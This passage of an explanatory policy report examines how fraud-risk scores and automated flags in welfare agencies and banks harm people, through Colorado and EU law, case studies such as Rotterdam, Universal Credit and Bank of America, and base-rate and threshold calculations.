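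Its definitions start out broad, covering technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, classifications or other information that guides or assists a decision about a person. A "consequential decision" can be a "decision, determination, or action" about a person's access to lending, insurance, housing, work, education, health care or public benefits. The word "action" could help people in Ruth's position, because stopping a payment is easier to describe as an action than as a decision.

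An output materially influences a consequential decision if it is more than a minimal factor in making the decision and affects the outcome. The statute says that an output can affect the outcome by ranking, scoring or classifying, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". On a narrow reading, the result itself must change, so a flag on a claim that is later approved does not count. A wide reading would cover a flag that turns a routine payment into a five-week investigation, because it altered how the agency reached its decision. The wide reading fits the words better, because they refer to *how* someone makes a decision. The attorney general may clarify the definition through rules, including presumptions and examples.

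A deployer that uses a covered system must tell people so beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. People have stronger rights after an "adverse outcome", such as a decision that denies a service or materially restricts access to it. The deployer must then describe the system's role within 30 days. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. Ruth would have to argue that the pause restricted her access to the benefit. A court might not accept that a temporary stop is an adverse outcome, because the definition mentions delay only in connection with worse prices or terms. Ruth could not bring the case under this law herself, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix the problem first.

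The attorney general must also adopt rules on the notices and on correction and review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin.

### Colorado's exclusions

Colorado excludes administrative routing and customer service triage, but only if they are routine processes that do not materially influence eligibility or access. A system that sends people to a queue where their payments stop is therefore not excluded just because it is called "routing". A separate exclusion covers tools that an individual uses solely to organise, translate or route information for human review. This exclusion does not have the same condition, but the word "solely" should rule out a model that scores people before it routes them.

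The exclusion for fraud prevention is much wider. The Colorado General Assembly removed "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from the definition of a consequential decision, with no exception for activities that materially influence access. It did the same for controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. A company's voluntary fraud checks are probably excluded too. The fraud clause mentions identity checks, monitoring and reporting controls that state or federal law requires, but these follow the word "including", so they look like examples rather than a complete list.

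The text of the law does not settle where an excluded activity ends. Suppose a lender's fraud model flags an applicant, and an employee then refuses the loan. The lender could argue that everything after the flag was an activity relating to fraud prevention, while the applicant could argue that the refusal was an ordinary lending decision influenced by the score. The applicant's view seems more sensible, since otherwise a lender could take a refusal outside the law by running a fraud check first.

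Other limits depend on who uses the system. The law defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a public benefits office. The law lists public benefits as a covered area, which suggests that legislators meant it to apply to someone involved in them, perhaps the companies that run benefit programmes for the state. Health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the duties. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

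### One fraud score, three users

Suppose Ruth's agency bought its fraud model from a supplier that also sells it to lenders and payment companies. After her rent money stops, Ruth applies for a small loan, and her sister sends her money through a payment app. All three organisations run the same model, and her recent change of address raises her score to 81 each time. Each organisation holds the money, asks an employee to review the case and eventually clears her.

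| User of the score | EU AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | High-risk, and profiling rules out an exemption | Probably outside, because fraud prevention is excluded and a public office may not be a deployer |
| Lender | Outside if fraud detection is the main purpose, but at risk of being high-risk if the model is also meant to assess creditworthiness | Hold probably outside, but a loan refusal or price based on the score may be covered |
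| Payment company | Outside, because the use is not on the list | Probably outside, because fraud prevention is excluded |

Only the benefits office's use is clearly covered, and only in the EU. The model profiles Ruth in all three cases, but under the AI Act this matters only for the benefits office, because profiling prevents a provider from exempting a listed use but does not add uses to the list. Colorado covers lending and other financial services, but the legislature excluded fraud prevention. Without that exclusion, the lender and the payment company would have had to consider whether the score materially influenced their decisions.

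In the EU, the supplier's description of the model can affect whether the system counts as high-risk. If the supplier's brochure offers the model to benefits agencies, the system is high-risk for that purpose. The European Commission would reach the same conclusion if the supplier advertised a general fraud score, could foresee its use in benefits work and did not consistently exclude that use. Excluding it in the terms of service would not help a supplier whose marketing suggested otherwise. If the supplier had designed and sold the model only for payment companies, but the agency used it on benefit claims, the agency could take on the provider's duties. A benefits agency that buys a commercial fraud score should therefore read the supplier's statement of purpose before it signs the contract.

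### Whether the exclusions are justified

Some fraud checks have to be fast and partly secret. A payment company may have only seconds to stop a transfer to a scammer, and the person it protects is often its own customer. If it had to explain every hold in detail, criminals could learn which patterns to avoid. Banks also have legal duties to look for money laundering, and a second set of rules could conflict with them. These are good reasons to treat a payment company differently from a benefits office, which usually has time to write to a claimant before stopping her payments.

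There is also a more general case for keeping the high-risk category small. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. The slow progress on standards gives this argument some support. If legislators added every bank and insurer fraud model to the high-risk category, many more companies would have to meet requirements that the standards bodies have not finished translating into technical terms.

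But the need for secrecy supports excluding fraud checks from some duties, not all. A fraudster learns nothing useful when a supplier measures how often its model flags honest people, or when a bank records how long it holds their money. Under a separate clause of Colorado's statute, nobody has to disclose information if doing so would compromise a legally required fraud prevention programme, so the legislature could have kept fraud checks inside the law and let companies withhold the sensitive details.

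The argument that other laws already regulate these systems also needs checking in each case. A law against money laundering may have detailed rules on how a bank must find suspicious customers but few on what it owes a customer it wrongly suspected. Someone who relies on the argument should be able to name the rule that limits how long a hold can last or lets the customer challenge it.

The exclusions also depend on a system's purpose rather than on what happens after it flags someone, which determines the harm. The European Commission counts a bank account among the essential private services when a system assesses creditworthiness. A person who cannot use her account because of a fraud score has lost the same service, but the fraud-scoring system is outside the high-risk category. In the preamble to its 2026 amending regulation, the European Union warns that bias in risk-scoring tools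 can keep groups of people from public services even where the tools are not high-risk. The regulation therefore lets providers and deployers of such systems use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias, but does not require them to look for it.

A system excluded from these laws can still break others. Colorado's law leaves existing rights under discrimination and consumer law intact, and the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. If a payment company in the EU freezes an account without human review whenever the score passes 75, the customer can argue that the freeze was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

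## Tracing what a welfare fraud flag sets off

Ruth's benefits office, her lender and her payment company all used the same fraud score, but the law treated them differently. Each time, the harm came from the hold on her money, which neither a legal label nor an accuracy test would reveal. To find out whether a flag harms people, someone has to follow real cases from the moment the flag appears. Welfare fraud is a good subject because journalists, campaigners and public inquiries have obtained unusually detailed records.

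### How to trace a flag

The trace starts when the system produces an output and ends when an official makes the final decision. An evaluator lists every event in between, including those that only the claimant notices, such as a payment that doesn't arrive. For each event, the list should show who or what triggered it, how long passed before the next one, and what the agency told the claimant. Ruth's file looks like this:

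| Date | Event | Trigger | Days until next event | What the agency told Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The model scores her claim at 81 and the software flags it | Her new address, and the threshold of 75 that managers chose | 7 | Nothing |
| 10 March | Her £640 does not arrive | The standing instruction to stop payment | 9 | Nothing |
| 19 March | An officer opens the file and writes to her | Her turn in the queue | 8 | Which documents to send |
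| 27 March | Ruth posts the documents | The officer's letter | 14 | Nothing |
| 10 April | A second £640 does not arrive | The same instruction | 4 | Nothing |
| 14 April | The officer approves the claim and releases the arrears | The officer's decision | – | That her claim is approved |

The episode took 42 days. Ruth spent eight of them collecting her documents and the other 34 waiting for the agency. Nobody looked at her file until nine days after her first payment failed to arrive. A more accurate model might not have flagged Ruth, but the agency could also have shortened her wait by opening flagged files sooner.

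The evaluator can then separate the effect of the model from the effect of the agency's rules by changing one and keeping the other. Without the flag, Ruth would have received her money on 10 March. With the flag but without the instruction to stop payment, she would still have had to find her bank statements and lose a morning's wages, but she could have paid her rent. She missed her rent because of the flag and the instruction together, so it makes no sense to assign a percentage of that harm to each, but the evaluator can still see what removing the flag or the instruction would achieve.

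Some claimants, unlike Ruth, never receive the letter, can't find the documents or give up. The agency may then end their claims without finding anything wrong, so the trace needs a branch for them. The trace's dates should come from case records, since a manual describes only what staff are supposed to do. It should also include the longest waits, because a median doesn't show them.

### When the system issues the decision itself

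Two of the best-known failures of automated welfare are weak evidence about flags, because almost nothing happened between the system's output and the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If a person did not explain a difference, the scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The scheme treated the benefits as overpaid and demanded money back. *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2026) recounts a royal commission's findings that the scheme made recipients disprove the debt, replaced contact with compliance officers with online portals, and left many people with lasting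 distress.

Michigan's unemployment agency went further with a system called MiDAS, which between 2013 and 2015 compared records, sent questionnaires and in many cases issued a finding of fraud without any staff review. The penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. The state later re-examined more than 22,000 of these automated findings and reversed about 93% of them.

Both cases show how badly an agency can go wrong when nobody checks a computer's conclusion. They are poor arguments against a triage tool, because they don't show how much harm a flag does when an official investigates before deciding. But an agency can't prove its flags are harmless by pointing out that its staff make the decisions, whereas MiDAS made them automatically.

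### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is closer to Ruth's, because officials did review the applications the model flagged before a decision was made. The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk classification model trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the staff who checked an application were not told why its score was high, so they had to look for a fault without knowing whether there was one.

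Parents under suspicion had to produce contracts, timesheets and proof that they had paid their own share of the fees, and the authority often stopped their benefit in the meantime. The worst harm came afterwards, when the authority commonly reclaimed the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove part of their contribution. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. The authority also refused its usual payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. Many families fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, the government resigned a month later, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

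There is no reliable public count of how many of those parents the model had selected. The authority also found suspects in other ways. In 2014, for example, it stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childcare agency they used, a step that required no score for any individual parent. The strict recovery rule did not depend on the model either. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that rule until October 2019.

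The test used on Ruth's case helps here. If the authority had chosen applications at random and kept its recovery rule, it would still have ruined families over small gaps in their paperwork, though nationality would not have raised anyone's chance of being checked. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the unproven €300, a flag would usually have meant an unpleasant few weeks and a modest bill. Most of the financial damage therefore came from the recovery rules, while the model affected which families suffered it. That was still serious, because choosing people for checks partly by nationality is discriminatory even if the checks are mild. But the scandal is not good evidence that a risk score alone can bankrupt a family.

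### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam's model is easier to examine because the city gave journalists its code and training data after freedom of information requests. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, explains how it worked. The city pays welfare benefits to some 30,000 people and investigates thousands of them each year. In 2017 it began using the model, from the consulting firm Accenture, to give every recipient a risk score. People in the top 10% were at risk of an investigation. The city took over the model's development in 2018 and suspended it in 2021 after a critical external review.

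The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, children, command of Dutch, the length of their last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. Caseworkers' personal judgments supplied 54 of these. Caseworkers could also write general comments, which the system recorded as 1 if there was any comment and 0 if there was none. A note that someone "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as a note that they showed none. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed the fraud model. They influenced who came under suspicion without knowing it, and an evaluator who looked only at what happens after the score could easily miss their role.

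The model produced a score by combining the results of 500 decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. It had learned the questions from the files of 12,707 people whom the city had investigated before, about half of whom had broken the rules. The city had chosen those people through random selection, anonymous tips and checks on whole categories, such as all men in one postcode. If one group had been the subject of more tips, the model could have learned to give its members higher scores. The files included only 52 people under 27, when a proportionate sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised scores more than any other factor. The files also put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud under one label, so the model could not learn to distinguish them.

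The journalists rebuilt the system and changed an invented person's details one at a time. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where everyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing him to a woman moved the profile up 4,542 places. Two children added 2,134 places and the end of a long relationship another 3,267, which brought her to 26,758, just below that cutoff. Trouble paying bills added 1,959 and put her above it. The same change can raise one person's score and lower another's, because a decision tree applies different tests depending on earlier results.

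The journalists also scored about 12,700 real people from the training data. Parents were slightly more than twice as likely as others to be in the high-risk group, and people who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely as those who had. These people had all been under investigation before, so the ratios might differ among welfare recipients as a whole. A higher rate of flags also doesn't prove a higher rate of mistakes. The journalists asked for investigation results by group to check this, but the city refused to release them. The city's own evaluation found that on some measures the model did little better than random selection, so Rotterdam had little extra fraud detection to justify the unequal flags.

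An investigation could be deeply intrusive. Investigators searched one mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes in her home and questioned her about her private life in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED do not say that the model had selected her, and the city also used random selection and category checks. Her case therefore does not show how often the model led to investigations like hers. Selecting the same number of people at random would have spread such visits more evenly, but making them less humiliating would have required investigators to change their methods. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, for a similar purpose.

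### Universal Credit advances: same model, different consequences

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions provides the clearest evidence that an agency's rules determine how much harm a flag does. It automatically pays most of the Universal Credit advances its model rates as low-risk, while staff review the high-risk ones.

For some time, a flag also routinely stopped the claimant's payments. According to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, the senior official Neil Couling told MPs, "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend". He credited the change to feedback from claimants and elected representatives, and said that staff could investigate faster now that they had cleared a backlog from the pandemic. The department now pauses a claim only if the claimant does not answer investigators' questions. It has never published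 how many people the earlier practice affected. The department removed this harm by changing an instruction and clearing the backlog, without needing a more accurate model.

The remaining effect is the median delay of one day that the Department for Work and Pensions reported. A day may still matter to someone who asks for an advance because they cannot wait for their first payment, but the typical harm is now far smaller than Ruth's.

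The number of people affected is also secret, but it can be roughly estimated from other figures. Staff find fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in a random sample. The department paid £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimated that between nothing and £60 million of that, or at most 7.5%, was lost to fraud and error. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flagged requests would be. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's top civil servant, says that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. At that 22% rate, the model would have flagged about 32,000 requests to find those 7,000, and about 25,000 of them would have been genuine. If only 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 114,000 of the flagged requests would have been genuine.

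These estimates could be far off, because they use shares of money in place of shares of requests, and because the £60 million includes honest errors but leaves out fraud that the department stopped before paying. The department could easily resolve this by publishing both fraud rates, which it must know to calculate the figure of 2.9.

The model directly saved under £5 million over the same three years, or at most about £700 for each rejected request. Schofield adds that the department's controls as a whole have indirectly saved much more. That is plausible, because the department had faced around 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months before it introduced the controls, but his claim does not show how much of the improvement came from the model. The *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to MPs in July with an assessment of the model's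 effectiveness, may contain newer figures.

### Who waits, and what staff can see

The Department for Work and Pensions also compared how often the model flagged different groups and how often those flags were correct. The department counts a flag as correct if staff then refuse the request, so a flag that led to a wrongful refusal would count as correct. The table shows some of the results as ratios, where 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

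| Group | Compared with | Rate of flags | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

If the model flags 10 in every 1,000 UK nationals and is right about two of them, eight honest people have to wait. Among 1,000 non-UK nationals, it would flag about 23 and be right about four or five, so about 18 honest people would have to wait. A flag is almost equally reliable for both groups, but honest non-UK nationals are more than twice as likely to receive one. The result is worse for people aged 55 to 65, because the model flags them more often and is also wrong more often. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as expected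 for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but saw "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment.

It could not test most other characteristics that equality law protects, such as race and disability, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. Civil Service World quotes Amnesty International's objection that the department may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination. The objection has some merit, although making the questions compulsory would require claimants to disclose more sensitive data.

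The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, reached a more favourable view. The department showed it classified information, and the IMA was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It closed its inquiry in August 2026. The public cannot check that evidence, and the IMA was concerned with European citizens rather than all foreigners. Leaving nationality out of a model also does not prevent unequal results. Rotterdam's model did not include ethnicity or place of birth, but it included language skills, which partly stood in for them.

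Staff who review advance requests do not know which ones the model flagged, and the department also mixes in some low-risk cases. The campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a benefits fraud algorithm with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a similar arrangement, in which caseworkers received a random mix of high-score and low-score cases without the scores. Foxglove had hoped to bring a legal challenge but concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review.

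This finding deserves weight because Foxglove had strong reason to look for the opposite. But it covers only the caseworker's decision and leaves out who has to wait for one.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also looked into algorithms in the welfare system. As Qian notes, the department's 2022–23 accounts quoted the ICO's conclusion that there was no evidence of "undue harm or financial detriment" to people from them. This is the strongest official statement in the department's favour, but it is hard to reconcile with Couling's evidence, because even a temporary suspension of payment is a financial detriment in the ordinary sense. The ICO may have examined a period or a system without routine suspensions, or may not have regarded a temporary loss as undue. An evaluator who relies on its conclusion should find out which events between the flag and the decision it examined.

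### Housing benefit: what the figure of 200,000 means

Unlike the advances model, which delays a payment that has not yet begun, the department's Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative flags people who already receive money. According to *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, an algorithm scores more than two million recipients for the risk that their payments are wrong, and the department sends the roughly 400,000 highest-risk cases to local councils. Councils have had to take part since 2022. They must carry out a full review of almost every case and can usually skip only people they reviewed recently.

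The council writes to the claimant demanding documents, usually within a month. An official reassesses the award if the documents arrive in time. Otherwise, the council can suspend the benefit and later end it. According to Big Brother Watch, thousands of people have lost payments in this way. Some may have been hiding something, while others may have been ill or never received the letter. The official who ends the claim makes a formal decision, but bases it on the claimant's silence rather than on a finding that the award was wrong.

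According to Big Brother Watch, the algorithm flagged almost 380,000 people over three years who were receiving the right amount. News reports said that it had wrongly flagged 200,000 people, and Qian repeats that figure, but the 200,000 is only the part of the total that the department had not expected. In a pilot, 68% of high-risk cases had involved an overpayment, but in practice only 34% of reviews led to a change in payment. If the 380,000 people make up the other 66%, councils carried out about 576,000 reviews. At the pilot's rate, about 184,000 of those would have found nothing to change, which is roughly 200,000 fewer than 380,000.

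A success rate of 34% is not low for a system of this kind. The flags concern incorrect payments of any sort, so being among the 380,000 does not mean the department accused someone of fraud. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, because a change in payment could be an increase. An evaluator should ask whether councils count a claim that ends because nobody answered a letter as a change, since part of the 34% would then measure failure to reply.

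Some councils have used another system, called risk-based verification, to decide how much evidence a new applicant must provide. Applicants with low risk scores might send copies of their documents, while those with high scores might have to produce originals or accept a home visit. Big Brother Watch found that officials could raise a score in some circumstances but could not lower one that looked wrong, so they could not spare an applicant the extra checks.

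### The trial of AI selection for case reviews

The department's next use of AI could affect many more people. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check whether a Universal Credit claimant is receiving the right amount. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through one in the coming years. Their interviews with 22 people who had been reviewed led them to question whether the department can keep the process fair. The department has a strong financial reason to continue. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Schofield put the cost of the reviews at £300 million to £400 million a year and the savings at £3 billion to £4 billion.

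On 22 October 2026, a minister denied that AI models refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The minister also listed the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews among the Department for Work and Pensions' measures against fraud and error. The trial that IBTimes UK reported in November uses a model to help choose claims for those reviews. In practice, a review differs little from a fraud investigation, since the department describes flagged advance requests that staff refuse as "confirmed to be fraudulent".

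Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) shows what a review can do to someone through the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. The department had known about her history of suicidal thoughts since 2018. Her first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and led to a demand for nearly £2,000, although a complaints examiner later found that the department had given her wrong advice about her service charges. During this period, the department learned that distress over the review had led her to attempt suicide. It opened another review less than three months after the first ended, although its own rule requires at least six months between reviews. It apologised, then restarted that review in March 2026 and finished it in May. On 12 November it began another. Later that month, after she had complained again,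 it told her that she would face no more reviews.

Nothing in the article suggests that a model selected her, and her first review was not a false positive in the usual sense, because it led to a demand for repayment. Her case matters for the trial because it shows what the department's staff and procedures can already do to a person once a claim is under review. A model could improve this if it learned not to select accurate claims, or make it worse if a correction in one review raised the claimant's score for the next. An evaluation of the trial should therefore record how often the model selects the same person and whether the software enforces the six-month gap that staff failed to keep.

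## Estimating how many people are wrongly flagged: bank account freezes

The Department for Work and Pensions has never published the two fraud rates that would show how many honest people its advances model flags. Banks reveal even less about their models, although a bank can cut a customer off from all her money. But anyone who knows roughly how common fraud is and how often a system makes mistakes can estimate how many honest customers it flags. The number is often large because nearly all customers are honest.

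### From a payment to a frozen account

Fraud scoring aims to stop a fraudulent payment before the money leaves. Suppose Ruth's sister sends her £400 late one evening from a new phone. The payment company's model compares the transaction with past frauds, using features such as the amount, the hour, the device and whether the sisters have paid each other before, and produces a score in a fraction of a second. If the score is below the threshold, the money goes through. If it is above, the software raises an alert and typically holds the payment or, for a very high score, freezes the account, before anyone has looked at the case. The software may text Ruth's sister to ask whether she made the payment, and an employee usually gets involved only if she doesn't reply or phones to complain.

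Monitoring for money laundering mostly looks for patterns after payments have gone through, and people do more of the work. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the system Bank of America ran for itself and its broker, Merrill Lynch. Software and employees raised alerts about odd transactions. A program called Event Processor combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. A group that reached 20 points became a case, and staff investigated it. Groups below 20 points stayed in the system so that further alerts could raise their scores, but the program retired their alerts after 13 months without any investigation.

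Investigators decide whether to send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a bank must report transactions worth $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money, evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file the report after first detecting the facts. The report does not itself freeze the account. The bank decides separately whether to keep the customer, and a person usually has to approve closing an account.

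Anyone estimating harm should therefore decide which step to count. A false alert may not affect the customer if an investigator dismisses it, but one that triggers an automatic hold affects her before anyone can dismiss it.

### The base-rate calculation

A hypothetical bank has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the legitimate ones.

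| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

The precision is 9,000 divided by 108,900, or about 8.3%. The system flags about 11 legitimate accounts for every fraudulent one it catches. Most flags are wrong because the 1% error rate applies to almost 10 million legitimate accounts, while the 90% success rate applies to only 10,000 fraudulent ones.

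The bank could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate, since it classifies 9,899,100 of the 10 million accounts correctly. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy is close to useless when fraud is rare, so an evaluator should ask for precision and the number of honest people flagged.

Precision also depends on the share of fraudulent accounts in the test data. If a supplier tests the same system on a file in which half the accounts are fraudulent, about 99% of its flags will be correct, because the file contains far fewer honest accounts for each fraudulent one than a bank's customer base does. Rotterdam's welfare model was trained on a file of this kind. A buyer should recalculate any supplier's precision figure using the base rate of fraud among its own customers.

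The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on the period counted. If the bank runs the check every month and the errors fall at random, about 11% of honest customers will get at least one false flag in a year. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who travel often or send money abroad. Fewer people would get a false flag, but some would get several.

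Human review breaks down partly because there are too many alerts. An investigator who clears 20 a day would need 5,445 working days to clear 108,900, roughly a year's work for 25 people. A bank with ten investigators would need more than two years, so it must hire more staff, flag fewer accounts or let the software's conclusion stand without review.

### Moving the threshold

A bank can flag fewer accounts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more fraud. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows show plausible results for a lower and a higher threshold.

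| Threshold | Fraudulent accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9,700 (97%) | 499,500 (5%) | 1.9% |
| Original | 9,000 (90%) | 99,900 (1%) | 8.3% |
| Higher | 7,000 (70%) | 9,990 (0.1%) | 41.2% |

Raising the threshold avoids flagging 89,910 honest customers but misses another 2,000 fraudulent accounts, which is about 45 honest customers spared for each extra fraud missed. Lowering the threshold catches 700 more fraudulent accounts but flags another 399,600 honest ones, or about 571 for each extra fraud caught. These ratios are more useful than precision for choosing a threshold because they show the effect of the change itself. Whether 45 is too many depends on what happens to those people, since a text message asking them to confirm a payment is a much smaller harm than a month without money.

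The table assumes that higher scores mean higher risk, but Bank of America had evidence that this wasn't true of some of its scores. Its staff regularly sampled groups of alerts below the 20-point threshold to estimate how many would lead to a suspicious activity report if investigated. The SEC found that the share was higher for certain groups below the threshold than for some groups above it. A bank in that position can improve its score as well as move its threshold, and may be able to catch more fraud without flagging more honest people. The sampling was good practice, since a bank that investigates only what it flags can't know how much it misses. But Bank of America did not lower the threshold until December 2023, more than three years after it had the evidence.

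In a December 2024 order, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, criticised Bank of America's thresholds. The order described a "systemic failure", according to Vixio's *Latest Payments News*. In October 2026 the US Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion for violations of money-laundering and sanctions law. The bank had failed to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). Penalties on that scale give any bank a strong reason to flag more customers. However, a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so the missed reports do not show how many of those customers had done anything wrong.

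### Bank of America's fraud filter

Four years earlier, regulators had penalised the same bank for freezing the accounts of innocent people. During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for California and 11 other states. Cardholders could report withdrawals they had not made, and the bank had to investigate. Until late September 2020, its staff might compare where the withdrawal was made with the cardholder's address, look at cash machine footage or contact the cardholder.

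After reports of theft surged that summer, the bank began using an automated filter to process them. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the filter checked each report against three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no theft had occurred, refused a refund and froze the account. The people who had reported the thefts could not spend the benefits already in their accounts, and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into them.

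The bank knew or should have known that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* calls the filter a "simple set of flags", so it may not have been AI in any legal sense, though the effect on cardholders was the same.

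Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency before the bank would unfreeze an account. In August 2020 the agency was answering and resolving only 1% of incoming calls, so a caller would need about a hundred attempts on average. The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. Cardholders went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars.

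On 18 March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. Cardholders still couldn't use a blocked card, but they could unblock it by verifying their identity with the bank. The bank kept using the filter until 8 June. As with Universal Credit advances, the harm was reduced by changing what happened after a flag, without a better way of detecting fraud.

The CFPB found that the filter had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports of theft, or roughly 740 a day. The order gives no total for the fraudulent reports that the filter stopped, so the share of its rejections that were correct is unknown. The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 older reports from California that it had already investigated and paid, then took back the refunds.

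Bank of America neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to a $100 million penalty and had to compensate people for the rejected reports and for the time they could not access their money. The OCC (2022) imposed a further $125 million penalty and also ordered compensation. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* puts the total harm to customers at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The CFPB's order also forbids the bank to freeze an account solely because of an automated fraud filter, but this covers only unemployment benefit cards, not ordinary current accounts. The OCC ended its own order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the bureau ends it early, and the bureau's case page listed no termination in late June 2026. The CFPB did end a comparable order against U.S. Bank early (CFPB,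 2025, *U.S. Bank National Association*). According to the CFPB, that bank had frozen benefit cards on suspicion of fraud without giving people an adequate way to prove who they were.

### Freezes and closures since 2025

In September 2025 Thai police and banks widened their search for "mule accounts", which criminals use to pass on stolen money. An official at the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, said the freezes affected accounts that had received transfers from mule accounts (The Nation, *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday*, 2025). A market trader could therefore lose access to her money because a customer paid her from a mule account. The freezes seem to have followed traced payments rather than fraud scores, but the base-rate problem is similar because a criminal who spends stolen money in shops mostly pays honest people.

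The same official said an average of 10,000 accounts were flagged each week, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025). That figure counts all flags, not only mistaken ones, and leaves out people who were never flagged but changed their behaviour. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) described long queues at cash machines that September. The central bank later attributed the month's unusual withdrawals to fear of freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

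The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that Thai banks promised to release innocent people's money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days, and to hold only the suspicious sum rather than the whole account. A trader who received one tainted payment of 200 baht would then still be able to use the rest of her working capital.

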